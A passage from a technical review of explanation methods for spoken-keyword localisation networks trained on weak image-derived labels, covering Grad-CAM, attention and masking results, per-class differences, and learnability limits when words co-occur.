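Olaleye and colleagues give no figure for random pointing, but it can be estimated roughly from the captions' average length of 3.2 seconds. If a keyword lasts 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, a random point falls inside it 9 to 12% of the time. By this estimate, Grad-CAM was barely better than chance with either kind of label, and so was score aggregation with image-derived labels.

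The masked-out results for word-list labels are hard to reconcile. The method located only 28.2% of the keywords in the oracle test. Given how often this network detected keywords, $F_1$ after detection should be at most about 41%, even if every correctly located keyword was also detected, but the reported figure is 57.8%. The discrepancy may come from a different way of averaging over keywords, so it is safer to rely on the oracle figure.

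### The cost of image-derived labels

The best $F_1$ after detection falls from 79.8% with word lists to 25.2% with image-derived labels. Much of this loss occurs before any method tries to locate a word. According to Olaleye, the attention network's $F_1$ for detection alone was 84.3% with word lists and 32.7% with image-derived labels. For 22 of the 67 keywords, the network trained on image-derived labels did not assign a probability above 0.5 to any test recording.

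Detection therefore limits how high the localisation scores can go. Even if attention located every detected keyword perfectly, $F_1$ would rise only from 25.2% to 32.7%, and precision at ten would rise from 32.1% to 43.7%. Olaleye and colleagues suggest using separate models for detection and localisation, and expect large gains from a better image classifier.

But labels affect localisation too. In the oracle test, where detection doesn't count, masked-in still drops by 30 points and attention by 28. One would expect these drops if the network sometimes learns the wrong word from image-derived labels.

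Score aggregation fell the most in the oracle test, from 61.5% to 13.7%. Its network was also the worst detector with image-derived labels, finding only 11.3% of the spoken keywords. Its $F_1$ was 16.2%, compared with 80.9% with word lists. If the network had barely learned to recognise a keyword, its frame scores could hardly show where the keyword was.

### The harm done by intermediate max pooling

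Olaleye and colleagues also tried attention and masking with an encoder that has max pooling between its layers. This pooling keeps only the largest of every three neighbouring values, which shortens the sequence. Earlier work had found that it helped detection, but it made localisation much worse in the oracle test.

| Method and labels | Without intermediate pooling | With intermediate pooling |
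|---|---|---|
| Attention, images | 46.0% | 16.5% |
| Attention, word lists | 73.7% | 33.6% |
| Masked-in, images | 57.3% | 41.6% |
| Masked-in, word lists | 87.5% | 57.3% |

Their explanation is that pooling makes it harder to trace an output back to the features that produced it. The size of the encoder's window is consistent with this. If each pooling step moves three positions at a time, as is usual, the layer widths add up to a window of 137 frames, or about 1.4 seconds. That is more than twice the window of the other encoder and over 40% of an average caption. The content of a vector with a high attention weight may then come from a word more than half a second away.

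This would also explain why masked-in loses less than attention with image-derived labels. When only one segment remains, the window contains no other words. But the two encoders differ in depth as well as pooling (three layers versus six), so pooling may not explain the whole difference.

### Why Grad-CAM did so badly

With word lists, Grad-CAM's network detected keywords slightly better than the score-aggregation network, with an $F_1$ of 81.2%, but Grad-CAM found the right place only 13.3% of the time. Olaleye and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a first comparison in 2020 with 1,000 keywords. When they used Grad-CAM to look for "dress", it produced peaks on many different words.

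They conjecture that the method doesn't suit networks that can predict several keywords at once. In an ordinary image classifier, a higher probability for "cat" means a lower one for "dog". Spoken keywords don't have this trade-off, so the gradients for one keyword might pick up evidence for others. They did not test this explanation, and one reason to doubt it is that Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of a single class's score before the softmax function introduces the trade-off. The trade-off could still matter indirectly, through the features that a network learns in training.

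Pooling is another possible explanation. Grad-CAM's network had max pooling between its layers and again over the whole recording. In the example with two features, both reach their highest values at the second step, so max pooling over time discards the values at the other two steps. Small changes at the first step would not affect the output, yet Grad-CAM ranks that step highest because it averages the gradients over time and then applies the average to every step. The example shows that this error can happen, but not how often it happened in the experiments.

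Running Grad-CAM on the attention network without intermediate pooling would help distinguish these explanations. If Grad-CAM still performed near chance, pooling could not be the main cause.

### Differences between networks and methods

Only attention and masking are directly comparable, because they explain the same trained network. Grad-CAM and score aggregation each used a separate network, so their results depend on the network as well as the method. Masking works with any detector, so applying it to all the networks would have shown how much of the difference in results was due to the method. Olaleye and colleagues did not report such a test.

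The ranking of methods can also change with the details of training. A year earlier, Olaleye and Kamper found that score aggregation beat attention with word lists, scoring an $F_1$ after detection of 74.2% against 62.7%. In the later comparison, attention was ahead, 72.1% to 68.1%.

A more basic limit is that all three tests compare the scores with word boundaries. If a network relies on "surfer" to detect "ocean", the tests count scores that correctly show this as an error. Olaleye and Kamper sorted 100 randomly chosen results of the attention network by hand. The location was right in 48 and plainly wrong in 39. In another seven the network picked a single related word, and in six the attention was high on the keyword but also on other words. Related words were thus involved in a quarter of the 52 errors, and some of these errors may accurately show what the network used.

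Comparing the two kinds of labels helps show whether a low score comes from the attribution method or the network. Masked-in scores 87.5% with word-list labels, so it can find a keyword when the network has learned the right sound. Its lower score with image-derived labels is therefore probably due mainly to what the network learned. Grad-CAM is near chance even with correct labels, so label errors don't explain its failure.

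### Later results

*YFACC* is a collection of 6,000 spoken captions in Yorùbá, a language spoken mostly in Nigeria. One man recorded translations of English captions, and a native speaker marked by hand when the keywords occur in 500 test recordings. Olaleye and colleagues trained an attention network to find the Yorùbá equivalents of English keywords, using English labels derived from images.

| Training | Precision after detection | Oracle accuracy |
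|---|---|---|
| Random pointing | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Yorùbá, 5,000 recordings | 16.0% | 23.1% |
| Yorùbá, starting from an English network | 22.8% | 35.0% |
| English, 5,000 recordings | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| English, 30,000 recordings | 26.9% | 44.0% |

With the same amount of training data, the results for Yorùbá are not far below those for English. Starting from a network already trained on English speech improved results by more than the remaining gap between the languages. The Yorùbá task is harder in one way, because a translation may not contain the word that the English label names. For example, the translation of "wait for a ride" means "stands for a car".

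Nortje and Kamper (2022) replaced the written keyword with a picture in *Towards visually prompted keyword localisation for zero-resource spoken languages*. They compared every moment of a recording with every part of the query image and took the best-matching moment as the keyword's location. For training, they used pairs of examples that share a keyword, along with examples that lack it. When they chose the pairs from transcripts, $F_1$ for 34 keywords was 48.7%, compared with 32.2% for a network with written keywords. When an image classifier chose the pairs, $F_1$ fell to 24.2%.

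In *Improved Visually Prompted Keyword Localisation in Real Low-Resource Settings*, Nortje, Oneață and Kamper (2024) tried to choose pairs without transcripts. They took five or ten spoken examples of each keyword and searched the training recordings for similar sounds. The table shows $F_1$ for localisation.

| Query and training | English | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|
| Written keyword, image-derived labels | 32.2% | 26.9% |
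| Picture, pairs found by sound | 39.1% | 4.4% |
| Picture, pairs from transcripts | 50.1% | 44.1% |

About 70% of the pairs found by sound were correct in English, but only 37% in Yorùbá. Nortje and colleagues attribute the lower Yorùbá figure to the speech features used in the search, which came from a network that had not been trained on Yorùbá. With correct pairs, the same approach worked almost as well in Yorùbá as in English, so incorrect training pairs were the main obstacle.

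The most accurate recent method does not train a keyword network at all. Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Speech to Words through Images*, ran three image-captioning programs on the photographs and selected the recordings for which all three used the keyword. They then looked for a stretch of sound that these recordings share. If $\phi_{i,t}$ is the vector of speech features for recording $i$ at time $t$, the basic score is

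$$s_i(t) = \sum_{j \neq i} \max_{t'} \; \phi_{i,t} \cdot \phi_{j,t'},$$

which is high if a similar sound occurs somewhere in many of the other recordings.

Pirlogeanu and colleagues tested this on 10,000 English recordings from another collection, with 100 keywords, and required a whole segment instead of a single point. A segment counted as correct if its overlap with the spoken word was at least half of the total time the two covered. The new method's precision at ten was 67.1%, compared with 44.4% for an updated attention network. Attention peaks were too narrow to serve as segments, so the team extended each one to run from 0.1 seconds before the peak to 0.3 seconds after it.

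The new method's gain comes from finding more recordings that contain the keyword. Of its top ten results, 84.4% came from such recordings, compared with 53.8% for attention. Within those recordings, both methods placed the segment correctly about 80% of the time. The new method also has the advantage of using the photograph that belongs to each recording it searches, which the attention network does not use. Using transcripts instead of the captions to select recordings raised precision to 91.7%. Many of the remaining errors involve words that usually occur together.

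The accuracy of the labels again mattered more than their number. With a single captioning program, precision was between 39.1% and 52.0%. Requiring all three programs to agree left fewer recordings to compare, but a larger share of them contained the keyword.

In a follow-up, *Mapping Written Words to Spoken Words in a Different Language*, Pirlogeanu, Oneata and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Hindi speech with English keywords and again found that it outperformed an attention network. They also improved it by subtracting matches with recordings whose photographs the captioning programs had described without using the keyword.

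## Why attribution works better for some classes

The averages in the keyword experiments hide large differences between words. For the attention network with masked-in scoring and image-derived labels, Olaleye and colleagues report an $F_1$ after detection of 65.7% for "beach" but 1.4% for "dogs". The per-keyword scores leave out the 22 of 67 keywords that the network never detected.

### The link to the image classifier

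Olaleye and colleagues suspected that a keyword scores well if the image classifier can recognise it in pictures. They compared each keyword's $F_1$ with the classifier's average precision for that word, which is high if the classifier ranks examples containing the word above the rest. The two measures tended to rise together. "Beach", "soccer" and "snow" scored well on both, while "camera", "air" and "wearing" scored badly. Pictures are a poor guide to such words. For instance, almost everyone in a photograph is wearing something, whether or not the speaker mentions it.

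The link between average precision and $F_1$ is weaker evidence about localisation than it seems. $F_1$ also depends on detection, so good labels may help the network detect a word without helping to locate it. Common words also have an advantage on both measures. Even a random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of examples that contain the word. A better test would compare average precision with each keyword's oracle accuracy, which leaves detection out.

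"Football", "car" and "dogs" were outliers because the speech network localised them poorly even though the image classifier recognised them well. Olaleye and colleagues blame words that often occur in the same captions, such as "player" with "football". For each of several keywords, they also checked which word the network pointed at in the 20 recordings with the highest detection scores. It pointed at the keyword itself in all 20 for "soccer", 18 for "black", 17 for "yellow" and 15 for "football", but in only two for "car" and one for "dogs". Co-occurring words therefore can't fully explain the low $F_1$ for "football", which must come mostly from missed detections or from recordings further down the ranking.

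### Low scores from missed detections

Two keywords can have very different $F_1$ scores even if the network localises them equally well once it has detected them. Suppose "snow" and "camera" each occur in 100 recordings, and the network never detects either word in a recording that doesn't contain it. It detects "snow" 90 times and "camera" 20 times, and correctly localises 80% of the detections of each word.

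| | "Snow" | "Camera" |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 90 | 20 |
| Located correctly | 72 | 16 |
| Missed | 10 | 80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| $F_1$ | 0.84 | 0.28 |

As in the keyword experiments, only undetected words count as misses in recall, not misplaced ones. The real network detected only 28.2% of the spoken keywords, so low recall probably explains many of the low scores.

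The detection threshold may partly explain why some keywords do worse. Olaleye and colleagues used 0.5 for every keyword because it worked best on the tuning data. But the network is trained to match an image classifier's probabilities, and the classifier may never give "camera" a probability above 0.4. A network that matched those probabilities perfectly would never detect the word, even if it ranked every recording with "camera" above every recording without it. A separate threshold for each keyword would help in this case.

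Part of a difference in detection rates can come from the threshold. Akbasli and Serin (2026), in *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, trained a network to tell normal from abnormal sounds in stethoscope recordings of 736 children. Physicians had marked where each sound started and ended. The network detected 89% of the abnormal sounds in the shortest third of all sounds, but only 53% in the longest third. Its AUROC was still at least 0.90 within each third, meaning it ranked most abnormal sounds above normal ones. Adjusting the threshold for the longest third raised detection there to only 68%. Most abnormal sounds in the data were short, and the network had probably learned to treat length as a clue.

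### Telling the causes apart

Poor labels are the easiest cause to test for, because the test only involves comparing results from the two kinds of labels for each keyword. If attribution works as well for "camera" as for "snow" when the labels come from word lists, the image-derived labels were the problem.

One can measure the effect of a near-identical class by counting the other form of the word as correct. Among the top 20 recordings for "tree", the network pointed at "tree" nine times and at "trees" seven times, so accepting both would raise the count from 9 to 16. For "dogs", accepting "dog" would raise the count only from 1 to 3. Most of the other answers for "dogs" were number words, and Olaleye and colleagues think this happens because "dog" and "dogs" are different classes. If so, a similar class can cause errors even when the network rarely points at it.

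Short words are harder to hit by chance. In an average caption, random pointing finds a 0.2-second word about 6% of the time and a 0.6-second word about 19% of the time. Subtracting the chance rate from each keyword's accuracy removes this difference. Length is unlikely to be the main cause, though, since "beach" and "snow" have one syllable each and do much better than "camera" and "wearing".

The effect of rarity is harder to isolate because rare words also differ from common ones in other ways. One could test it by removing most of the training recordings that contain "beach", a common word, and retraining the network. Any large drop in the score for "beach" would then be due to the smaller number of examples.

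Evidence can also be spread over the whole input, as a speaker's voice is spread over a recording. If hiding the highest-scoring fifth of the recording harms the network's prediction no more than hiding a random fifth, no single stretch matters much, unless the recording contains the same evidence twice. Hiding increasingly large shares shows how much of the recording the network needs.

Comparing recordings with and without a competing word can show whether it makes the network miss the target word. If the network finds "ocean" whenever nobody says "surfer", but misses it when somebody does, "surfer" is the likely cause.

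### Stronger and longer evidence

In ordinary recordings these causes overlap. To avoid this, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) made artificial signals for *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* Each signal was a series of 150 random values with one pattern added at a random position. In four datasets the pattern was twice as strong in one class as in the other, and in another four it was twice as long. They trained two kinds of network on each dataset and applied gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion (masked-out scoring).

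Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the time steps inside the pattern have the highest scores. A long pattern does better on this measure by chance, so they corrected for the share $\pi$ of the signal that the pattern fills:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{area} - \pi}{1 - \pi}.$$

Random scores give about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The figures below are their results averaged over the two networks and three attribution methods.

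| Pattern | Weak | Strong | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Attribution worked better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets. The exception was the level shift, a stretch in which all values are higher by the same amount. Baer and colleagues think the methods highlighted the edges of the shift instead of its whole length, so a longer shift left more of the marked span without high scores.

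Strength probably matters because a weak pattern is hard to tell from noise at any one time step. The weak patterns were no larger than the noise's standard deviation. The result for length has another possible explanation. A network can recognise a short wave only by detecting that it stops, so the noise just after the wave is also evidence. An attribution that highlights this noise may be faithful, but it scores lower because the noise lies outside the marked span.

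Attributions often scored better for the other class in deletion tests. Baer and colleagues hid time steps from highest attribution score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and measured how much lower the predicted probability was in the first case. This difference was larger for the class with the weaker or shorter pattern in six of the eight datasets. With occlusion on one network, for example, the corrected score was 0.31 for weak sine waves and 0.68 for strong ones, but the deletion scores were 0.56 and 0.23. Across datasets and classes, the correlation between corrected and deletion scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. A claim that attribution works better for one class therefore needs to specify the test.

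### Classes defined by what is missing

Some classes are defined by what the input lacks, so attribution methods have no specific part of it to find. For example, a recording of healthy lungs is normal because it contains no crackles or wheezes.

Akbasli and Serin hid patches of each lung sound's spectrogram and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. For abnormal sounds, 40.7% of the attribution lay between about 280 and 620 hertz, where crackles and wheezes have most of their energy. For normal sounds, 67.9% lay above the cut-off of the filter applied to the recordings, where almost no sound was left. The network did not need this region, since a version trained without it had practically the same AUROC (0.969 compared with 0.967). These percentages are averages over many sounds, and the maps for individual sounds were less reliable. The individual maps agreed slightly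 better with maps from a network whose final layers had been randomised than with integrated gradients.

Akbasli and Serin also measured the share of attribution that fell inside the marked sounds, but they report it by task, not by class. The share was 0.80 when the network separated normal from abnormal sounds, and 0.67 when it separated normal sounds, crackles and wheezes. The marked sounds filled 0.70 and 0.63 of the clips, so both shares were only a little above what evenly spread attribution would give. The researchers warn against reading the maps as locations.

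Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found a similar imbalance between the two classes in FordB, a collection of engine-noise measurements. Deletion scores for one class were clearly positive with the better attribution methods, but scores for the other stayed close to zero whatever replaced the hidden values. The researchers suspect that the network associates the replacement values with one of the classes. Hiding evidence for that class could then make the network more confident in it instead of less. The same could happen with any class that means nothing unusual is present.

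Missing evidence may also explain two earlier results. In the hospital records Jain and Wallace used, attention weights mattered much more for patients with diabetes than for the others. Attributions for spoken commands were least consistent for the location, which many commands don't mention.

### Genuine and fake speech

A genuine voice may have recognisable features of its own, so a detector of fake speech has no obvious "nothing here" class. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) made two Grad-CAM maps for every recording, one for the detector's "genuine" score and one for its "fake" score. They then used forced alignment to find which speech sounds the maps highlighted.

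The "genuine" maps tended to peak near the boundary between two speech sounds, at a median distance of 10 to 15 milliseconds. The "fake" maps tended to peak inside a sound, 37 to 56 milliseconds from the nearest boundary. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the detector recognises natural speech by the transitions between sounds and fake speech by the steadier parts. But the speech features come from a transformer, so a peak at a boundary may reflect sound from elsewhere in the recording. Automatically placed boundaries can easily be off by 10 milliseconds or more.

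These figures compare where the maps point for each class, not how accurate the maps are. Nobody had marked the right evidence in these recordings, and Taylor and colleagues did not test whether hiding the highlighted sounds changed the detector's output. The "genuine" maps could therefore be more or less faithful than the "fake" ones.

Attribution also varies widely within the "fake" class. The test recordings came from 16 systems for producing fake speech. The detector recognised two of them about equally well, but about 21% of the attribution in the "fake" maps fell on pauses for one and 8% for the other, so an average for all fake speech would describe neither system well.

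### Averages and small samples

How one averages determines how visible a weak class is. If class $c$ has $n_c$ examples and accuracy $a_c$, and there are $C$ classes, the two usual averages are

$$\text{over examples} = \frac{\sum_c n_c\, a_c}{\sum_c n_c}, \qquad \text{over classes} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c a_c.$$

Suppose a network locates a common keyword correctly in 80% of 900 recordings, and each of two rare keywords in 10% of 50 recordings. Its accuracy over all 1,000 recordings is 73%, but its average over the three keywords is only 33%. Akbasli and Serin's results show the same kind of gap in detection. Their network recognised 94% of normal sounds, 80% of wheezes and similar sounds, and 70% of crackles. Because 83% of the sounds were normal, its accuracy over all sounds was 90%, while its average over the three classes was 81%.

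An average over classes can still hide a complete failure. If deletion scores are 1 for one class and 0 for another, the average is a respectable 0.5. In their study of engine noise and other signals, Baer and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty of half the difference between the classes, which gives 0 in this example. With two classes of equal size, the adjusted score is always the score of the worse class:

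$$\frac{s_1 + s_0}{2} - \frac{|s_1 - s_0|}{2} = \min(s_1, s_0).$$

On FordA, another engine-noise dataset, occlusion averaged a deletion score of 0.205 on one network but had an adjusted score of −0.001. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero.

The adjustment is less strict with more classes because it uses the average difference over all pairs of classes. If six classes score 1 and a seventh scores 0, the adjusted score is still 0.71, so reporting each class separately is safer.

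But separate scores need enough examples. If a method locates a share $a$ of $n$ independent examples correctly, an approximate 95% interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

The Yorùbá collection of Olaleye and colleagues has 500 test recordings for its 67 keywords. If each recording contained two of the keywords, the average keyword would occur about 15 times. An accuracy of 50% for one keyword would have a confidence interval of roughly 25% to 75%. Narrowing that to plus or minus five points would take about 385 examples.

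The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, which they often aren't. Akbasli and Serin had a median of 18 sounds per child, so they calculated their intervals by resampling children instead of sounds. When they tried to predict the type of illness from 1,903 sounds, the AUROC was 0.70, but the interval ran from 0.57 to 0.80 because the sounds came from only 74 children. With all 736 children, the AUROC was 0.58, with an interval of 0.54 to 0.62. The English keyword recordings aren't independent either, since five captions describe each photograph and many captions share a speaker.

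## Co-occurring words in the training data

When a keyword network locates the wrong word, that word often describes the same kind of photograph as the keyword. The table gives Olaleye and colleagues' counts for the 20 top-ranked test recordings per keyword. They used masked-in scoring on the attention network trained with image-derived labels.

| Keyword | Keyword chosen | Other words chosen most often |
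|---|---|---|
| "ocean" | 0 | "surfer" 11, "surfboard" 4, "wave" 3, "surfing" 1, "surface" 1 |
| "air" | 0 or 1 | "snowboarder" 11, "bike" 2 |
| "swimming" | 3 | "pool" 16, "swim" 1 |
| "dogs" | 1 | "three" 8, "two" 6, "dog" 2, "puppy" 1 |
| "ball" | 5 | "soccer" 9, "player" 2, "basketball" 2 |
| "car" | 2 | "race" 7, "red" 4, "racetrack" 2, "raises" 2 |
| "face" | 0 or 1 | "climbing" 7, "rock" 5 |
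| "pink" | 0 or 1 | "girl" 8, "girls" 2, "young" 2 |
| "orange" | 0 or 1 | "red" 9 |
| "football" | 15 | "player" 4, "players" 1 |
| "pool" | 18 | "swimming" 1, "swimmer" 1 |

Some counts are uncertain because Olaleye and colleagues list only the five most common words for each keyword.

Co-occurrence doesn't explain every row equally well. The network usually chose "football" correctly, even though it co-occurs with "player". Co-occurrence may not explain "orange" and "red", because the image classifier may confuse the two colours or speakers may disagree about what to call them.

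The network chose "pool" for "swimming" 16 times, but "swimming" for "pool" only once. The number of captions that contain both words is the same for either word, so it can't explain this difference. How often each word occurs without the other must also matter, and so must what the pictures show in those cases.

A few of the chosen words are related to the keyword only by sound. "Surface" resembles "surfer", and "raises" resembles "race". The network has probably learned to connect the sound of "surf" with "ocean" and that of "race" with "car". Olaleye and colleagues also show a recording in which the network chose "red" for "car". The speaker said "red scarf", which sounds much like "red car".

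The counts mix errors on recordings that lack the keyword with errors on recordings that contain it. On average, fewer than half of this network's top ten recordings contained the keyword, and if nobody says "ocean", the highest score has to fall on something else. Olaleye and colleagues don't report how many of the 20 recordings contained each keyword, so the table doesn't show how often the network scored "surfer" above "ocean" when both words were present.

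Co-occurrence can mislead much simpler methods too. For their Yorùbá captions, Olaleye and colleagues calculated how strongly each Yorùbá keyword was associated with each English one, a basic way to find translations. The Yorùbá word for "wearing" was associated with "shirt", "red" and "football", apparently just because these words occur in the same captions.

### What the labels leave open

Suppose every training recording contains either both "ocean" and "surfer" or neither. Let $a(x)$ be 1 if recording $x$ contains "ocean" and 0 if not, and let $b(x)$ be the same for "surfer". Then $a(x_n) = b(x_n)$ for every training recording $x_n$. For any loss $\ell$ that compares a prediction with a label $y_n$, it follows that

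$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(a(x_n), y_n\big) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(b(x_n), y_n\big).$$

The two rules fit the labels equally well, whatever the labels are, and more recordings of the same kind would not change this. Training may still favour one rule, for example because "surfer" is easier to recognise, but that is not evidence of which word the label names. The training data would be the same if the label had been meant for "surfer".

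Doran and Ray (2014), in *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions*, describe the same problem with pictures. Someone wants a program to find pictures of spoons, but every example with a spoon also contains a fork, and no fork appears without a spoon. The second condition is essential because if some pictures contained only a fork, their labels would show that the person is not looking for forks.

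The network could also learn a rule that involves both words. The table shows what four possible rules predict, assuming the labels for "ocean" are correct.

| Words in the recording | Label | "Ocean" | "Surfer" | Either word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only "ocean" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only "surfer" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

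Recordings with "ocean" but not "surfer" contradict the "surfer" rule and the rule that requires both words. Only recordings with "surfer" but not "ocean" contradict the rule that accepts either word. A network that follows this rule never misses "ocean", but it may give "surfer" the higher score when both are present.

Suppose that 500 of 30,000 training utterances contain "surfer" or "ocean", and 96% of those 500 contain both. Only the other 20 help to distinguish the words. If 12 of them contain only "surfer" and eight contain only "ocean", and the correct label depends only on "ocean", a rule that accepts either word mislabels 12 utterances, or 0.04% of the training set. Almost perfect detection is therefore no evidence that a network has learned the right word.

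Doran and Ray worked out how much data is enough when the words do sometimes separate. In terms of the keyword task, let $c(x)$ be the probability that a recording has the label, given that it contains the sound $x$. With correct labels, $c(x) = 1$ for the sound of the keyword. They assume that $c(x) \le 1 - \gamma$ for every other sound, which means that at least a share $\gamma$ of that sound's occurrences are in recordings without the label. Under this assumption, a suitable learner can tell the right sounds from the wrong ones with a number of examples on the order of

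$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma}\left(d \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon\gamma} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to accept, $\delta$ is the probability of a worse result, and $d$ measures how flexible the set of possible rules is.

In the example with 500 utterances, "surfer" occurs in 492, 12 of which lack "ocean", so $\gamma$ is at most about 0.024. If the least separable word occurred without "ocean" half the time, $\gamma$ would be 0.5. Ignoring the logarithm, the guarantee requires about 20 times as many examples in the first case as in the second. The guarantee gives a sufficient number of examples, and a real network may need fewer.

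They also prove that a much cruder method can work if only a ranking is needed. This method gives every sound the label of its recording and trains an ordinary classifier to predict these labels, even though they are wrong for the other sounds in recordings that contain the keyword. With enough data, the classifier's scores approach $c(x)$, which is 1 for the right sounds and lower for all others. The guarantee requires far more examples, because the number needed grows with the fourth power of $1/\gamma$. But the keyword task only requires a ranking, because the predicted location is the point with the highest score.

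Word-list labels name several words at once, which raises the question of whether a learner can match every sound to its word. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, give a condition that makes this possible. If $S$ is the set of labels for a training example, they define

$$\alpha = \min_{w \neq w'} P(w \in S \text{ and } w' \notin S).$$

If $\alpha$ is above zero, each label sometimes appears without each of the others, and enough data will separate them all. With eight utterances in 30,000 that contain "ocean" but not "surfer", $\alpha$ is at most about 0.0003. The proof assumes that a word's sound depends only on the word itself, which isn't quite true of speech because neighbouring sounds affect each other.

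Developers can estimate $\alpha$ from the labels before training. For 67 keywords, this means checking 4,422 ordered pairs. If one keyword in a pair never appears without the other, the network may learn the wrong word, even if it later performs well on every detection test.

### When the wrong word scores higher

Image-derived labels can leave the choice between words open, and they can even favour the wrong word. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, proved a lemma about this for photographs labelled with what they show but not where.

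They treat a photograph as a collection of patches, each of which shows one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. Each cue $M$ gets a score equal to the probability that a picture has the label "duck", given that it contains the cue:

$$s(M) = p(Y = 1 \mid M).$$

The lemma concerns whether some threshold on this score can separate the object from the background. It states that this is possible if and only if

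$$\frac{p(Y = 1 \mid M_{\text{object}})}{p(Y = 1 \mid M_{\text{background}})} \ge 1$$

for every pair of an object cue and a background cue, apart from pairs with zero probability.

If every object cue scores at least as high as every background cue, one can place the threshold between the two groups. If water scores higher than a duck's feet, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

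The same thing can happen with words. In this invented example, the labels come from an image classifier.

| Word spoken | Utterances | With the label "ocean" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ocean" | 40 | 36 | 0.90 |
| "surfer" | 60 | 57 | 0.95 |

Pictures of surfers nearly always show the sea, so the classifier usually gives them the label. But a speaker may mention the ocean when the picture shows only a thin strip of water, which the classifier misses. The ratio is 0.90/0.95, or 0.947, so the condition fails. A threshold of 0.93 selects only "surfer", one of 0.90 selects both words, and no threshold selects only "ocean". If a recording contains both words, "surfer" gets the highest score. More data of the same kind would not help, because these scores are already the exact probabilities.

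Choe and colleagues use Bayes' rule to split the ratio into two factors. For the words, this gives

$$\frac{p(\text{label} \mid \text{ocean})}{p(\text{label} \mid \text{surfer})} = \frac{p(\text{ocean} \mid \text{label})}{p(\text{surfer} \mid \text{label})} \cdot \frac{p(\text{surfer})}{p(\text{ocean})} = \frac{36}{57} \cdot \frac{60}{40} = 0.947.$$

The first factor compares how common the words are in utterances with the label, and the second corrects for how common they are overall. Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with photographs of ducks, which contain much more water than feet. That example covers only the first factor. Water is also common in pictures without ducks, so the second factor lowers its score.

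#### Why correct labels prevent a reversal

With word-list labels, every utterance that contains "ocean" has the label, so the share for "ocean" is 1 and no other word can exceed it. "Surfer" can equal it only if every utterance that contains "surfer" also contains "ocean".

In that case the ratio is exactly 1, which satisfies the lemma's condition, but no threshold can separate the words. The lemma avoids this problem by assuming that scores vary continuously, so two cues practically never have the same score. Words can have exactly the same score, so for them the ratio must be strictly greater than 1.

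Likewise, if a patch definitely shows a duck's feet and the labels are correct, the picture must be labeled "duck". Water can score higher than the feet only if some pictures of ducks lack the label, or if the patches called "duck's feet" also occur in pictures of other birds.

#### How far the lemma reaches

Choe and colleagues conclude that if a background cue scores higher than an object cue, "no [weakly supervised object localisation] method can make a correct prediction". The lemma doesn't prove this, because it covers only methods that score each cue by the probability of the label given that cue alone. A method can also compare different combinations of cues.

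| Words in the recording | Recordings | With the label "ocean" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Only "ocean" | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Only "surfer" | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

The label appears with 140 of the 150 recordings with "ocean" (0.93) and 91 of the 95 with "surfer" (0.96). "Surfer" has the higher score, so the lemma applies. But "surfer" scores well only because "ocean" is nearly always present too. Among recordings with just one of the words, the label appears far more often with "ocean". A method that compares these recordings can find the right word from the same labels, without locations, although the five recordings with only "surfer" are a small sample.

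In the earlier example with 40 and 60 utterances, this comparison favours "surfer", however much the two words overlap. Four utterances with "ocean" lack the label, compared with three with "surfer". Leaving out the utterances that contain both words removes the same ones from each group, so the "ocean" group still has one more unlabelled utterance, although it is smaller by 20. The label therefore accompanies "surfer" alone more often than "ocean" alone, and the counts give no reason to favour "ocean".

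Choe and colleagues' experiments give some practical support to their broader conclusion. They compared class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, with five newer methods designed to locate objects better. They chose each method's settings using the same number of pictures with marked objects. The newer methods scored 0.5 to 3.7 points lower than class activation mapping, averaged over three datasets and three types of network. The newer methods had evidently not solved the problem, but these results don't show how much of it was due to co-occurring objects.

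### What a trained network uses

Olaleye and colleagues write that words which often occur together are "very challenging" for any localisation method to tell apart without additional information. This is right if the aim is to find the word that the label names. When the words always occur together, the weak labels contain nothing that could identify the right one, so the task is impossible without additional information.

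We can still find out which word a trained network relies on by testing it on each word alone. After training, the network is a fixed function that gives an output for any recording, including one that contains only "surfer". Two networks may agree on every recording in which "ocean" and "surfer" occur together, even if one responds to "ocean" and the other to "surfer", but they will differ on recordings that contain only one of the words.

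These two tests are enough to distinguish all four rules in the earlier table. A network that has learned "ocean" responds only to "ocean", and one that has learned "surfer" responds only to "surfer". If it accepts either word, it responds in both tests, and if it needs both words, it responds in neither. (When either word is enough, there is still the problem of dividing the credit between them in a recording that contains both.)

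Masked-in scoring is already a version of this test, because it runs the network on one segment at a time. If the segment containing "surfer" gets the highest score for "ocean", the network assigned "ocean" a higher probability from that segment alone than from any other in the recording.

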